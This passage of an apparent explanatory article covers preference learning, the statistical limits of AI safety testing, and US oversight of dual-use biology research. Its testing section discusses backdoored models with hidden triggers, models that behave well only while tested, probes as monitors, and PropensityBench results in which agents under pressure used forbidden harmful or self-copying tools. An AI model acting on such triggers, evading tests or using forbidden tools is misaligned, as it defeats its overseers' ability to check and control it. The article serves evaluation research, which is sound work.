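For large $\beta$, the worst-case distortion of standard reward learning is at least about twice that of Nash learning from human feedback, which does best by this measure. The distortion of standard reward learning can also grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to its starting point, as developers normally require. Nash learning does not use scores. It looks for a way of answering that does as well as possible in direct comparisons with any rival. In the three-option example it would choose A, which beats both of the others. But it would still leave out the grant, because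 with two options it picks the one the majority prefers.

### Learning a spread of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives every answer a range of possible scores. In one version the network produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and training fits them to the comparisons through

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

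where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. In the other version the network assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. A wide spread suggests that hidden context matters for that answer, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily narrow it.

For a whole dataset, they compute an explained-variance figure,

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]},$$

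the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. They tested it on Anthropic's collection of comparisons, in which judges assessed some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With means and standard deviations, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and only 0.53 on the two together. The version with ten scores gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered the figure both times, as it should. But 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and a single objective in the other, so the number is useful only for comparing datasets under the same method.

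Siththaranjan and colleagues also had to hide the context more thoroughly than the original data did. Most questions in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke a harmful answer, and reward models used this to identify which objective applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. The effect would presumably have been weaker on the original data, where the questions partly revealed the context.

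A spread also lets the developer score cautiously, using a score near the bottom of the range, here the lowest percentile, instead of the mean. The test used 187 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, each with one safe and one harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply 25.1% of the time. The ten-score version did so 32.1% of the time when it used the mean, and 13.4% when it scored cautiously. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. With cautious scoring, the mean-and-deviation version's rate fell only to 20.3%, or nine pairs fewer than the standard model. These figures are for reward models, and nobody trained a chatbot on the cautious scores.

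Cautious scoring is the right response to rare harms, but it would not help the low-income students. Scoring by a low percentile penalises any answer whose value varies between contexts, whether a few people suffer from it or a few people benefit. In the mean-and-deviation version, an option that loses 80% of its comparisons with a rival must have a lower mean than the rival, and a wide spread lowers its score further, so caution makes the original mistake worse when the benefit is rare.

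A more recent version of the idea drops the normal curve, which has only one peak and so can't represent two opposed camps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a network to turn random noise into a score in a series of small steps, and run it 32 times per answer to get a sample of scores. They also measured how often people disagreed, and found that when several people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings were at least two points apart for 43% of answers. In a set of repeated comparisons, judges took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs. People disagreed much less about harmlessness, with complete agreement on 87% of the examples.

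The model's scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers on which human ratings were polarised, but also for 38% of the answers on which people roughly agreed, so separate clusters are weak evidence of a real dispute. The learned spread of scores seemed more useful for deciding when to withhold a verdict than for improving the verdict. Subtracting a fraction of the standard deviation from the mean improved the choice of best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points in every test, while declining to judge the most uncertain 30% of cases produced gains of 4.6 to 7.3 points on one of the two benchmarks.

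### Why the judges disagree

Neither the win rates nor a spread fitted to them can show why people disagree. Suppose again that the grant information wins 20% of its comparisons. A fifth of students might always want it, or every student might waver and pick it one time in five. Or 60% might never want it, while the other 40% don't care and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such cases, however many a developer collects.

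The developer can tell the three cases apart by asking the same student twice. Two different students disagree 32% of the time in every case. A student asked twice never disagrees with herself if a fixed fifth of students want the information, does so 32% of the time if every student wavers, and does so 20% of the time on average if some students don't care and toss a coin. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between students. A "no preference" button then separates students who don't care from those who care but waver. Noise should be averaged out, lasting differences call for different answers to different users, and widespread indifference suggests asking a better question.

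The supporting experiments use simulated judges, and the method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Real people remember their first answer or try to be consistent, which would make their preferences look firmer than they are. Repeating the question also shows only that a student's preference is stable, so a developer needs other evidence to learn how much the grant matters to her. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each judge are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, while one is not. They add that the time a judge takes to answer can also indicate how strong a preference is.

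### Stating the context first

The alternative is to give the reward model the context. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) make the case for this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, starting from a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if the person making it means it to hold in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. Pitis and colleagues argue that many comparisons of AI answers, perhaps most, require non-basic judgments. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and advice on etiquette depends on where the user lives.

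They divide the task into guessing the context and judging within it. Let $\Delta_z$ be the true advantage of one answer over another in context $z$, and $p(z)$ the probability of that context given the question. The overall advantage $\Delta$ is the average of $\Delta_z$ with weights $p(z)$. If hats mark the model's estimates, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p(z) - \hat p(z)|.$$

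The first sum is the error in judging within each context, and the second is the error from misestimating how common each context is. Suppose a model correctly estimates the value of the grant information to each group, but its estimate of the share of students with low incomes is 5% when the real figure is 20%. The first sum is zero, and the second is $10 \times 0.15 + 1 \times 0.15 = 1.65$. This equals the actual error, because the model estimates an advantage of −0.45 when the true value is +1.2, so the wrong estimate of who is asking reverses the verdict.

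A more detailed context makes answers easier to judge, but the context itself becomes harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context could be "the preferred answer is B", and the only task left would be guessing it. Pitis and colleagues suspect that moderately detailed contexts can be useful, because one fact about a user can settle many different comparisons. If so, it may be better to pay people to describe contexts than to have them rank more answers to vague questions.

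This only works if reward models' scores depend on the context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write pairs of contexts that reverse the preference between two answers to the same prompt. One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer about nutrition and history is better for a student in a nutrition class, and the answer about sales and supply chains is better for an entrant in a business competition. The dataset has 10,167 such pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. When people checked 100 samples for each type of context, they agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time.

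Without the context, every model scored close to 50%, as the design guarantees. Existing models scored between 68% and 93% when the context was a one-sentence criterion, and between 63% and 81% when it was a description of the user's situation. A seven-billion-parameter model that Pitis and colleagues trained on their own data reached 98.5% with criteria and 96.2% with descriptions. Part of that gain came from training on the same kind of material as the test. On a separate dataset where context also decides the answer, the training raised accuracy from 68% to 79%.

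Existing models also sometimes ignored the context. When the instructions asked them to rate poor answers above good ones, several still preferred the good ones most of the time. Real comparisons from Chatbot Arena had no recorded context, so GPT-4 supplied one. When it guessed the context from the question and the two answers, the trained model's accuracy improved by only about one point, from 77% to 78%. When it wrote the context after seeing which answer the person had chosen, accuracy rose to 91%. The last figure is partly circular, but the gap suggests that guessing the context is now harder than applying it.

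An experiment with five invented users supports this. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the test set as each user would, and the trained model predicted the labels. Its average accuracy was 53% without a profile, 76% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo inferred from 32 of the user's choices, and 80% with the real profile. Without a profile, its accuracy for two of the users was only 31% and 37%, well below chance, because its default assumptions conflicted with their tastes. Real people may be harder to predict than users simulated by a language model. The dataset is also mostly in English and contains only single questions.

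### Which remedy for which decision?

Pitis and colleagues object that a spread of scores doesn't settle which answer is preferred. In the pizza example, it could at best show that people disagree about both essays, which doesn't help a student who needs one of them. The objection is fair when the user is available to give the context. But an overseer who has to grade an answer before anyone has used it has no context to state, so a warning that people would disagree is useful. A spread also needs no extra labels, whereas someone has to write down or infer the contexts.

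*MiCRo* combines the two approaches. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) first train several scoring functions on ordinary comparisons, without telling the model who made each judgment or with what aim. They then use examples with stated contexts, 50 for each quality such as clarity or humour, to learn which functions to trust in each context. Accuracy was 82% on a test drawn from Pitis and colleagues' dataset, compared with 66% for a single reward function trained on the same comparisons. On another dataset the gain was only two points. A single function trained on a much larger general collection reached 80% on the first test, and the combined method was only one point better. Shen and colleagues prove that a single function must leave some error when groups of judges differ, but more varied training data seems to recover much of the lost accuracy.

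Examples of a user's past choices may be a poor substitute for a stated context. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some of the examples given to personalised reward models, and the models' predictions rarely changed. The models may have been relying on the topics of a user's earlier questions instead of on what the user preferred. Pitis and colleagues' method avoids part of this problem by first turning the choices into a written profile.

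Recording context also lets a developer reweight old judgments when a product later finds new users. Suppose the college assistant moves to schools where 60% of students have low incomes. If the company recorded each judge's income, it can recalculate and find that the grant information would now win 60% of its comparisons. The single fitted score still reflects the first customers and doesn't show that they were mostly rich. But the company can reweight only by differences it thought to record, among people it thought to ask. If all the judges were teenagers and the next users are adults returning to college, neither the income labels nor a spread of scores will show what those adults need.

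## How much can tests reveal about situations they did not sample?

Tests of a finished model, like the judgments used to train it, cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. In the simplest case, a tester runs the model on $m$ inputs, picked at random from some usage profile, and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^m$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

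$$(1-p)^m = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

A model with a failure rate above $3/m$ would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of $m$ tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 300 tests without a failure, a model could still be failing 1% of the time, and after 3,000 it could still be failing 0.1% of the time.

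The rule gives a ceiling on the failure rate, which makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that such cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends starting from what the evaluator already knows. After 100 clean tests, the ceiling is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million requests. But if a long record of similar models suggests one failure in 100,000, the sensible forecast is about ten failures. Assuming no prior knowledge doesn't produce a single forecast, because two standard "uninformative" starting assumptions put the expected failure rate after those 100 tests at 1.0% and 0.5%.

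The ceiling also holds only for the usage profile that the tester sampled. Suppose one kind of request makes up one in 10,000 test inputs and the model always fails on it. A random sample of 3,000 tests has a 74% chance of missing it, in which case the tester will report a ceiling of 0.1%. In an office where half of all requests are of that kind, the model will fail half the time. An integrator who knows that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in its product as in the tests can multiply the ceiling by ten, but no multiplier is large enough to account for requests that the tests could never have included.

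### A model with a hidden switch

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, worked out how wrong an estimate can be when tests and real use differ in this way. The model in the proof has a hidden switch that a few inputs, called triggers, turn on. On all other inputs, it answers exactly as a safe model would. Triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones, and $L$ is the extra harm the model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

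The tester wants to estimate the average harm in real use but doesn't know whether the model is safe or has the switch. For any method of estimating from $m$ random tests, the expected error in the worse of the two cases is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Take $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 0.8$. In real use, the unsafe model does 0.4 more harm than the safe one. The tests miss every trigger with probability $0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$, and both models then give the same results. The tester has to give both the same risk estimate, which is off by at least 0.2 on average over the two. Multiplying by 0.90 gives an expected error of at least 0.18. Srivastava's less direct proof guarantees half of that, about 0.09.

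Random testing finds the first trigger after 1,000 tries on average. Finding one with 95% probability takes about 2,996 tests, in line with the rule of three (roughly 3 divided by the trigger rate), and 99% takes 4,606. After 2,996 tests, the bound on the error falls to 0.005. But one trigger is enough to tell the models apart only because the proof has two possible models and a fixed $\delta$. A real tester who sees one failure in a thousand tests still doesn't know how often users will cause it. The added harm is 0.0008 if real use resembles the tests and 0.4 if half of all real inputs are triggers.

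### Choosing the inputs and looking inside

Testers rarely sample blindly. They try inputs that look likely to cause trouble and follow up on strange answers. For a tester who can choose every input, Srivastava's bound is only

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon),$$

or about 0.0002 with the same numbers, some 500 times smaller than before.

The bound is 500 times smaller when the tester can choose inputs because of how the proof places the triggers, so it doesn't show that choosing inputs makes testing 500 times more accurate. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so each input has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, and 100 tests find one at most 10% of the time, whatever the tester chooses. But users' inputs then also hit triggers at the rate $\varepsilon$, on average. The harm that the tester could overlook therefore shrinks from $\delta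 L = 0.4$ to $\varepsilon L = 0.0008$, and the bound shrinks with it.

A trigger can be rare in tests and common in use only if something connects it to what users do, such as the weather where a car's owner lives. A tester who thinks of the weather can drive the car in snow on the first day. So the value of choosing inputs depends on how well the tester can guess what later users will do differently, a factor the theorem leaves out.

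Another possibility is to inspect the model's internals with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the switch is on. If the probe recognises a share $\alpha_1$ of triggers and correctly passes a share $\alpha_0$ of other inputs, its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$. A tester can correct for its known mistakes. With both shares at 90%, a probe that flags 26% of real inputs implies that $(0.26 - 0.10)/0.8 = 20\%$ of them are triggers. According to Srivastava, estimating the average harm to within $r$, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing by more, takes

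$$m = \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

real inputs and as many test inputs. For this probe, with $r$ and $\eta$ both 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each.

Requiring real inputs is a serious limitation, because an overseer who must decide before release has none. A substitute sample adds error in proportion to how far it differs from real use. Someone who has real inputs and can score the harm of each answer could get the same accuracy by averaging about 740 scores. The probe is more useful when real inputs are available but nobody can tell how much harm followed from the answers. Even then, the figure of 62,000 inputs looks optimistic, because the tester must learn how harmful triggers are from test inputs, where triggers are rare. Among 62,000 test inputs, the probe would flag about 56 triggers along with some 6,200 ordinary inputs.

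### Regularities that make testing easier

These bounds describe the worst model the assumptions allow, and Srivastava says they don't show that ordinary trained models have such switches. The worst case requires a model that shows no sign of trouble unless an input exactly matches a trigger. If behaviour changes gradually between similar inputs, a tester can notice a problem from inputs close to a trigger, and if the bad inputs share a topic, finding one leads the tester to the rest.

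In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a regularity of this kind. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that looked harmless once may have a small probability of producing a dangerous answer. They estimated that probability for each query and found that the largest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries. From small samples, they could forecast behaviours such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times more queries. This makes the rule of three much less limiting, because even a sample without a failure contains information about how close the model came to one. But the forecast covers more queries of the same kind, and a new kind of user may bring different ones.

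Tests cannot directly cover every kind of use of a general model. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that the number of tests needed for a given coverage grows exponentially with the number of ways tasks can vary. If each feature of a task has ten settings, three features make 1,000 combinations and eight make 100 million. Burden's alternative is to measure an underlying ability and use it for prediction. If maze size explains when a system fails, a tester can estimate the largest maze it reliably solves and predict its results on new mazes. This works only if the system fails more often on tasks the tester considers harder. Burden imagines a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. A single measure of chess ability would predict that program's results badly.

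Language models sometimes behave like that chess program. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models choose pronouns, then added a little surrounding text that should have made no difference but changed the choices a great deal. The gender of a pronoun referring to somebody unrelated became the best predictor of the answer. Gender stereotypes had clearly influenced the choices without the added text, but with it their influence weakened or disappeared. Depending on the model, 19–52% of cases showed a dependence on context that simpler effects could not explain. Testing for stereotypes only in isolated sentences would therefore have revealed behaviour that largely disappears in running text.

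### From answers to conduct

To learn about a model's honesty or caution, testers often describe a situation and ask the model what it would do, or have it pick from a list of actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are weak evidence of how a model acts. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its developer will replace it tomorrow, that it has access to the file system, and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would have to piece the facts together from an email about a new release, chatter about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have to act without a list of options.

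Inferring how a model will act from its answers therefore requires two assumptions. One is that its answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and memory. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another study they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary.

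The other assumption, that behaviour in some real situations generalises to the rest, is the more important one for reusable capabilities, because even a test with a realistic agent depends on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give three reasons for doubt:

- The situations that matter are all those in which someone might deploy the agent and it could do harm, which rules out very little.
- A few test drives can show that a car is safe because it will behave much the same on other roads, but nobody can assume this of a system with such complex behaviour.
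- For a broad quality like safety, a handful of serious lapses can overturn the verdict, however well the system behaves the rest of the time.

The third point relies on the same arithmetic as a rare use with a large loss. Together, the points make a good case against certifying a model as "safe" or "honest" based on one test. They are less persuasive against narrower claims, such as that one model is more cautious than another. Researchers can test whether that kind of difference carries over by measuring the same tendency in several settings.

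### PropensityBench

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what twelve models did when a forbidden tool was the only way to finish a task. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, meaning attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gain resources. Each scenario gives the agent a task and two simulated tools. The instructions permit one tool, forbid the other and describe the harm the forbidden one would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is not its own.

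The agent first works without pressure for up to 12 turns. It then receives as many as 12 increasingly insistent messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. The messages come in six versions, which concern a deadline, money, scarce resources, the agent's own survival, an offer of more power, or weaker supervision. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent ever uses the forbidden tool.

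| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

A tester who applied no pressure would have rated Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as equals. Under pressure, one used the forbidden tool in an eighth of the scenarios and the other in more than three quarters. Across all twelve models, the published scores with and without pressure correlate at 0.68, so results without pressure partly predict results under pressure.

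The tool's name also mattered a great deal. Sehwag and colleagues renamed a tool for forcing an "escalation" of access privileges as one for enabling "direct log access", without changing its function or the warnings. Changes of this kind nearly quadrupled o4-mini's score. When asked, the models answered in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the forbidden tool, so they had not misunderstood the rules. This supports the complaint about questionnaires.

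General capability was almost unrelated to safety. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.10 between the scores and the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They describe this in one place as a link between capability and risky choices and in another as a link between capability and safety. Those would be opposite results, but the correlation is so small that it makes little difference. With only twelve models, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Still, the result rules out assuming that a more capable model will resist pressure better. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and had the worst score.

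The percentages are hard to apply to real work. Real tools sometimes start working again, but the permitted tool in these tests never did. The runs with pressure also lasted up to 156 turns, compared with 12 for those without, and a longer run offers more chances to slip. An agent with a constant 0.4% chance per turn of using the forbidden tool would do so in 46% of full-length runs, close to the average score, even if pressure had no effect. A different test length would therefore have produced different scores, though length can't be the whole explanation, because models that failed did so on average at the second or third of the twelve pressure levels, often immediately after a message.

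### When tendencies do carry over

The same benchmark provides some of the better evidence that tendencies carry over. Models that used forbidden tools more often in biosecurity also did so in other domains. Across the twelve models, scores under pressure in biosecurity correlated at 0.92 with those in cybersecurity and 0.93 with those in self-proliferation. An overseer could have learned from any one of these domains which models to worry about in the others. The rates themselves carried over much less well. The average was 34% in biosecurity and 56% in cybersecurity, and o4-mini's rate rose from 4% to 31%. All the domains also shared one format, with a broken tool and rising pressure, so some of the agreement may reflect how models respond to that format.

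*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that had less in common. Six models steered a drone past obstacles in uncertain wind, decided how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. In each task, the model first reported how risky the situation seemed, then chose one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive. This separates a model that underrates a danger from one that rates it as high and still acts aggressively. Sun and colleagues ran 100 trials per model, with varying conditions, and fitted a curve that gives the expected action at each level of perceived risk. The curve's average height, between 1 and 5, measures the model's boldness.

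Five of the six models ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Dropping it after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but only slightly. If the orders were random, five given models would rank identically in all three tasks once in 14,400 times, and at most once in 2,400 times if the researchers could pick which model to leave out. The models' order by how sharply they reacted to rising risk was not stable across tasks. An overseer with only the drone results would also have been wrong about Grok 4, and could not have told from the ranking that it was the exception.

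*Machine individuality* (2026) offers more modest support. It analysed 74.9 million word ratings by ten open-weight models. Each model had its own quirks, and its quirks on thirteen kinds of rating helped predict its quirks on a fourteenth. Rating words is very different from handling a patient or a budget, but the result suggests that models differ in ways that extend beyond a single task.

Changing the surrounding task can alter how much a model values things without changing its broad priorities. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models, which chose either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes across different categories remained stable, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome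 for another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. In a separate test on 15 countries, all five models leaned further towards the Global South than their average when writing a video script, and further towards the Global North when there was no surrounding task. Tests with no surrounding task are common because they look neutral, but here their results were near one end of the range.

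To weigh a model's possible uses, an overseer needs to know how often it behaves in a certain way, as well as how it ranks against other models. Suppose an overseer has found that one model is bolder than another and must choose between them for a hospital. The ranking helps somewhat. But to judge whether the bolder model is safe enough, the overseer needs to know how often it will take a dangerous risk there. Both PropensityBench and the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues suggest that a rate measured in one setting can be several times too high or too low for another.

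Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose checking a test for a tendency before relying on it. Researchers would train some models to have a known bad tendency, then see whether the test detects it under different scaffolds and in different situations. If the test regularly misses it, there is no reason to trust the test on other models. Success with a varied set of examples would justify some confidence, except about a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. Such a model has the switch from Srivastava's proof, and more tests of the kind it recognises will not turn the switch on.

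## How is research reviewed when others could misuse its results?

Once an experiment is published, anyone who reads the methods can try to apply them, and the reviewers who approved the work will probably never know who did. In *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, Rappert (2014) describes a full risk assessment, in which reviewers would have to estimate the probability that unknown people will use the findings to develop an unknown means of harm at an unknown time. They would then have to estimate the damage, given whatever countermeasures exist by then.

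Life-science reviewers first check whether an experiment would give a microbe or toxin certain dangerous properties, such as the ability to defeat a vaccine. A biologist can often judge that from the research proposal without knowing anything about terrorists. Reviewers consider the eventual user later, if at all, when they decide whether the work should go ahead and on what conditions.

### Seven experiments of concern

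The approach goes back to a 2004 report by a committee of the US National Academies under Gerald Fink. It recommended that existing biosafety committees review seven kinds of experiment before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, increase its transmissibility, change the range of hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon. The first six describe changes to a microbe, and only the last mentions a use.

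Experiments on the committee's list needed a review, but the committee did not expect reviewers to refuse them. Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, describe how leniently the committee treated three controversial experiments that journals had already published. In one, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mouse plagues unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The committee replied that experts could have predicted the result and that publication usefully warned other scientists. It was similarly relaxed about the synthesis of poliovirus, which informed scientists had known was possible since 1981. Kelle and Dando attribute this leniency partly to the fact that the committee's members were mostly life scientists, and partly to its mandate, which put the progress of biotechnology first.

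The committee's argument is weaker for reviews done before an experiment starts. If experts could have predicted the mousepox result, attackers learned little from its publication, but a reviewer should also have predicted it.

On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In 2007 the board proposed that the scientist leading a project should be the first to assess it, and that the default should be "unfettered progress and communication of science".

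### "Reasonably anticipated" and "directly misapplied"

The board also recognised that people could misuse almost any biology, so it needed a narrower category. The government adopted a version of that category in 2012 as "dual use research of concern". ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, defines this as research that, on current understanding, "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield something that "could" be "directly misapplied" to pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

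The first phrase limits reviewers' responsibility to results that a competent person would expect at the time, so nobody can fault them later for missing a real surprise. But whether a result was expected depends on whose knowledge counts. The mousepox result surprised the people who ran the experiment, while the Fink committee considered it predictable. The 2024 version of the definition, which the University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* reproduces, partly closes this gap by also covering research that "does provide" such a result, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

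The word "directly" in the definition excludes results that are still far from causing harm. Without it, a basic discovery about how viruses enter cells would count, because it might contribute to a weapon after years of further work. However, a result that an expert team could apply within weeks may be useless to an amateur. Rappert notes that biological weapons also require practical skills that no paper can convey. Reviewers must therefore have some user in mind when they call a result directly usable, but the definition doesn't specify one. The 2024 version drops "directly" and instead covers misuse that needs "no, or only minor, modification", which describes the remaining work better but still doesn't specify who would do it.

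People who apply these rules find the wording hard to use. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop about the 2024 policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" or "reasonably". Another was puzzled by "minor modification" and imagined a diligent scientist who decides that bioterrorists could use some basic research. The participant said this scientist would not be wrong, but might not be right either.

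### The dispute over the bird flu papers

The best-known case began in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had each made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 sometimes infects people but doesn't spread easily from person to person. The work clearly fell into the Fink committee's transmissibility category, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped fund it. But the government had not yet acted on the advisory board's 2007 proposal, and the board reviewed the work only after the teams had written it up for *Science* and *Nature*.

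By then the experiments were finished, so the board could only advise on what to publish. It first recommended leaving out details that might help someone misuse the results. About 40 flu researchers declared a voluntary moratorium on such experiments. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard unpublished information about the work and favoured publishing both papers in full, once officials had settled how to explain them to the public. In late March the board reversed its position and supported publishing revised versions of both papers, one by a unanimous vote and the other by 12 to 6.

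The viruses had not changed between the autumn and March. The board explained that new information had made it less worried that the papers would immediately enable harm, and more confident that they would benefit public health. One member disagreed, complaining in a leaked letter that the board had been biased towards finding a way "out of this difficult situation" and had not made a robust analysis. It is hard to tell who was right, because nobody could check the vote against the 2007 framework that the board said had guided its discussion. As Rappert points out, that framework described who should review what but gave no method for weighing benefits against harms.

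Kelle and Dando describe another difficulty. According to two scientists who wrote about the episode in 2014, the board was supposed to consider deliberate misuse, but its discussion drifted to accidental release. The probability of deliberate misuse depends on people's intentions, which the board often knew nothing about. Laboratory accidents are easier to think about because the people and the building are known. But removing details from a paper does little to prevent an accident in the laboratory where the work took place.

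The benefits were just as uncertain. Supporters valued the finding because it suggested that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic if similar mutations arose in nature. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague, Galvani, argued that other methods would be safer and more useful for surveillance and vaccine design.

In early 2013, the health department turned part of this argument into a funding rule. It would pay for work on such a virus only if the virus could evolve naturally. The biosecurity scholar Epstein, whom Kelle and Dando quote, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. Research on a virus that would never arise naturally would protect people from a disease they were unlikely to face, yet the virus could still escape from a laboratory. The rule made benefits easier to assess, as the Fink list had done for risks. Virologists can investigate whether a mutation is likely in nature,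 even if they can't predict what a discovery will be good for.

### Lists of agents and lists of outcomes

In March 2012, during the dispute, the government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern. It covered only projects that involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including H5N1, and fell into at least one of seven listed categories of experiment. A second policy in 2014 used the same two lists and gave research institutions their own duties.

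A list of agents is easy to apply because a biosafety officer can look up a name, but it misses dangerous work on anything not listed. ASPR acknowledges that research outside the lists may also be of concern, but the federal government did not oversee any extra reviews that institutions chose to do.

A list of outcomes can cover a microbe that nobody has thought of yet, but someone has to predict what the experiment will do, and many ordinary experiments match the outcomes listed. A workshop participant told Gillum and colleagues that researchers at one university changed the host range of low-risk microbes "all the time", and that reviewing every such project with *E. coli* would be a great deal of work. Another participant said that people need a list for guidance, but once they have one, they treat everything outside it as automatically acceptable.

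Separate rules for potential pandemic pathogens had moved earlier towards judging research by its expected outcomes. In 2016, the advisory board recommended judging such research by the properties of the pathogen it would create, and federal guidance followed in 2017. The 2024 policy combined this system with the dual-use policies and dropped the No Blue Sky principle. Epstein objected that researchers could now argue that the value of their findings in a future pandemic justified the risk of starting one. Because nobody can measure the value of fundamental research, he thought this argument could justify any risk.

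The 2024 policy never took effect. On May 5, 2025, a day before it was due to start, an executive order required agencies to revise or replace it. The order also directed the White House science office to issue guidance on suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and most of it is routine. In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for projects it considered dangerous.

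### The policy of July 2026

The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. Its drafters call it a shift from a "list-based approach" to a "risk-based approach". The policy no longer lists agents and instead covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm living things, supplies or natural resources. It still lists seven outcomes, most of which resemble the Fink committee's.

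| Outcome in the 2026 policy | Closest item in the Fink report |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | Virulence |
| Disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine | Defeating a vaccine |
| Resistance to useful prevention or treatment, or evading detection | Drug resistance and evading detection |
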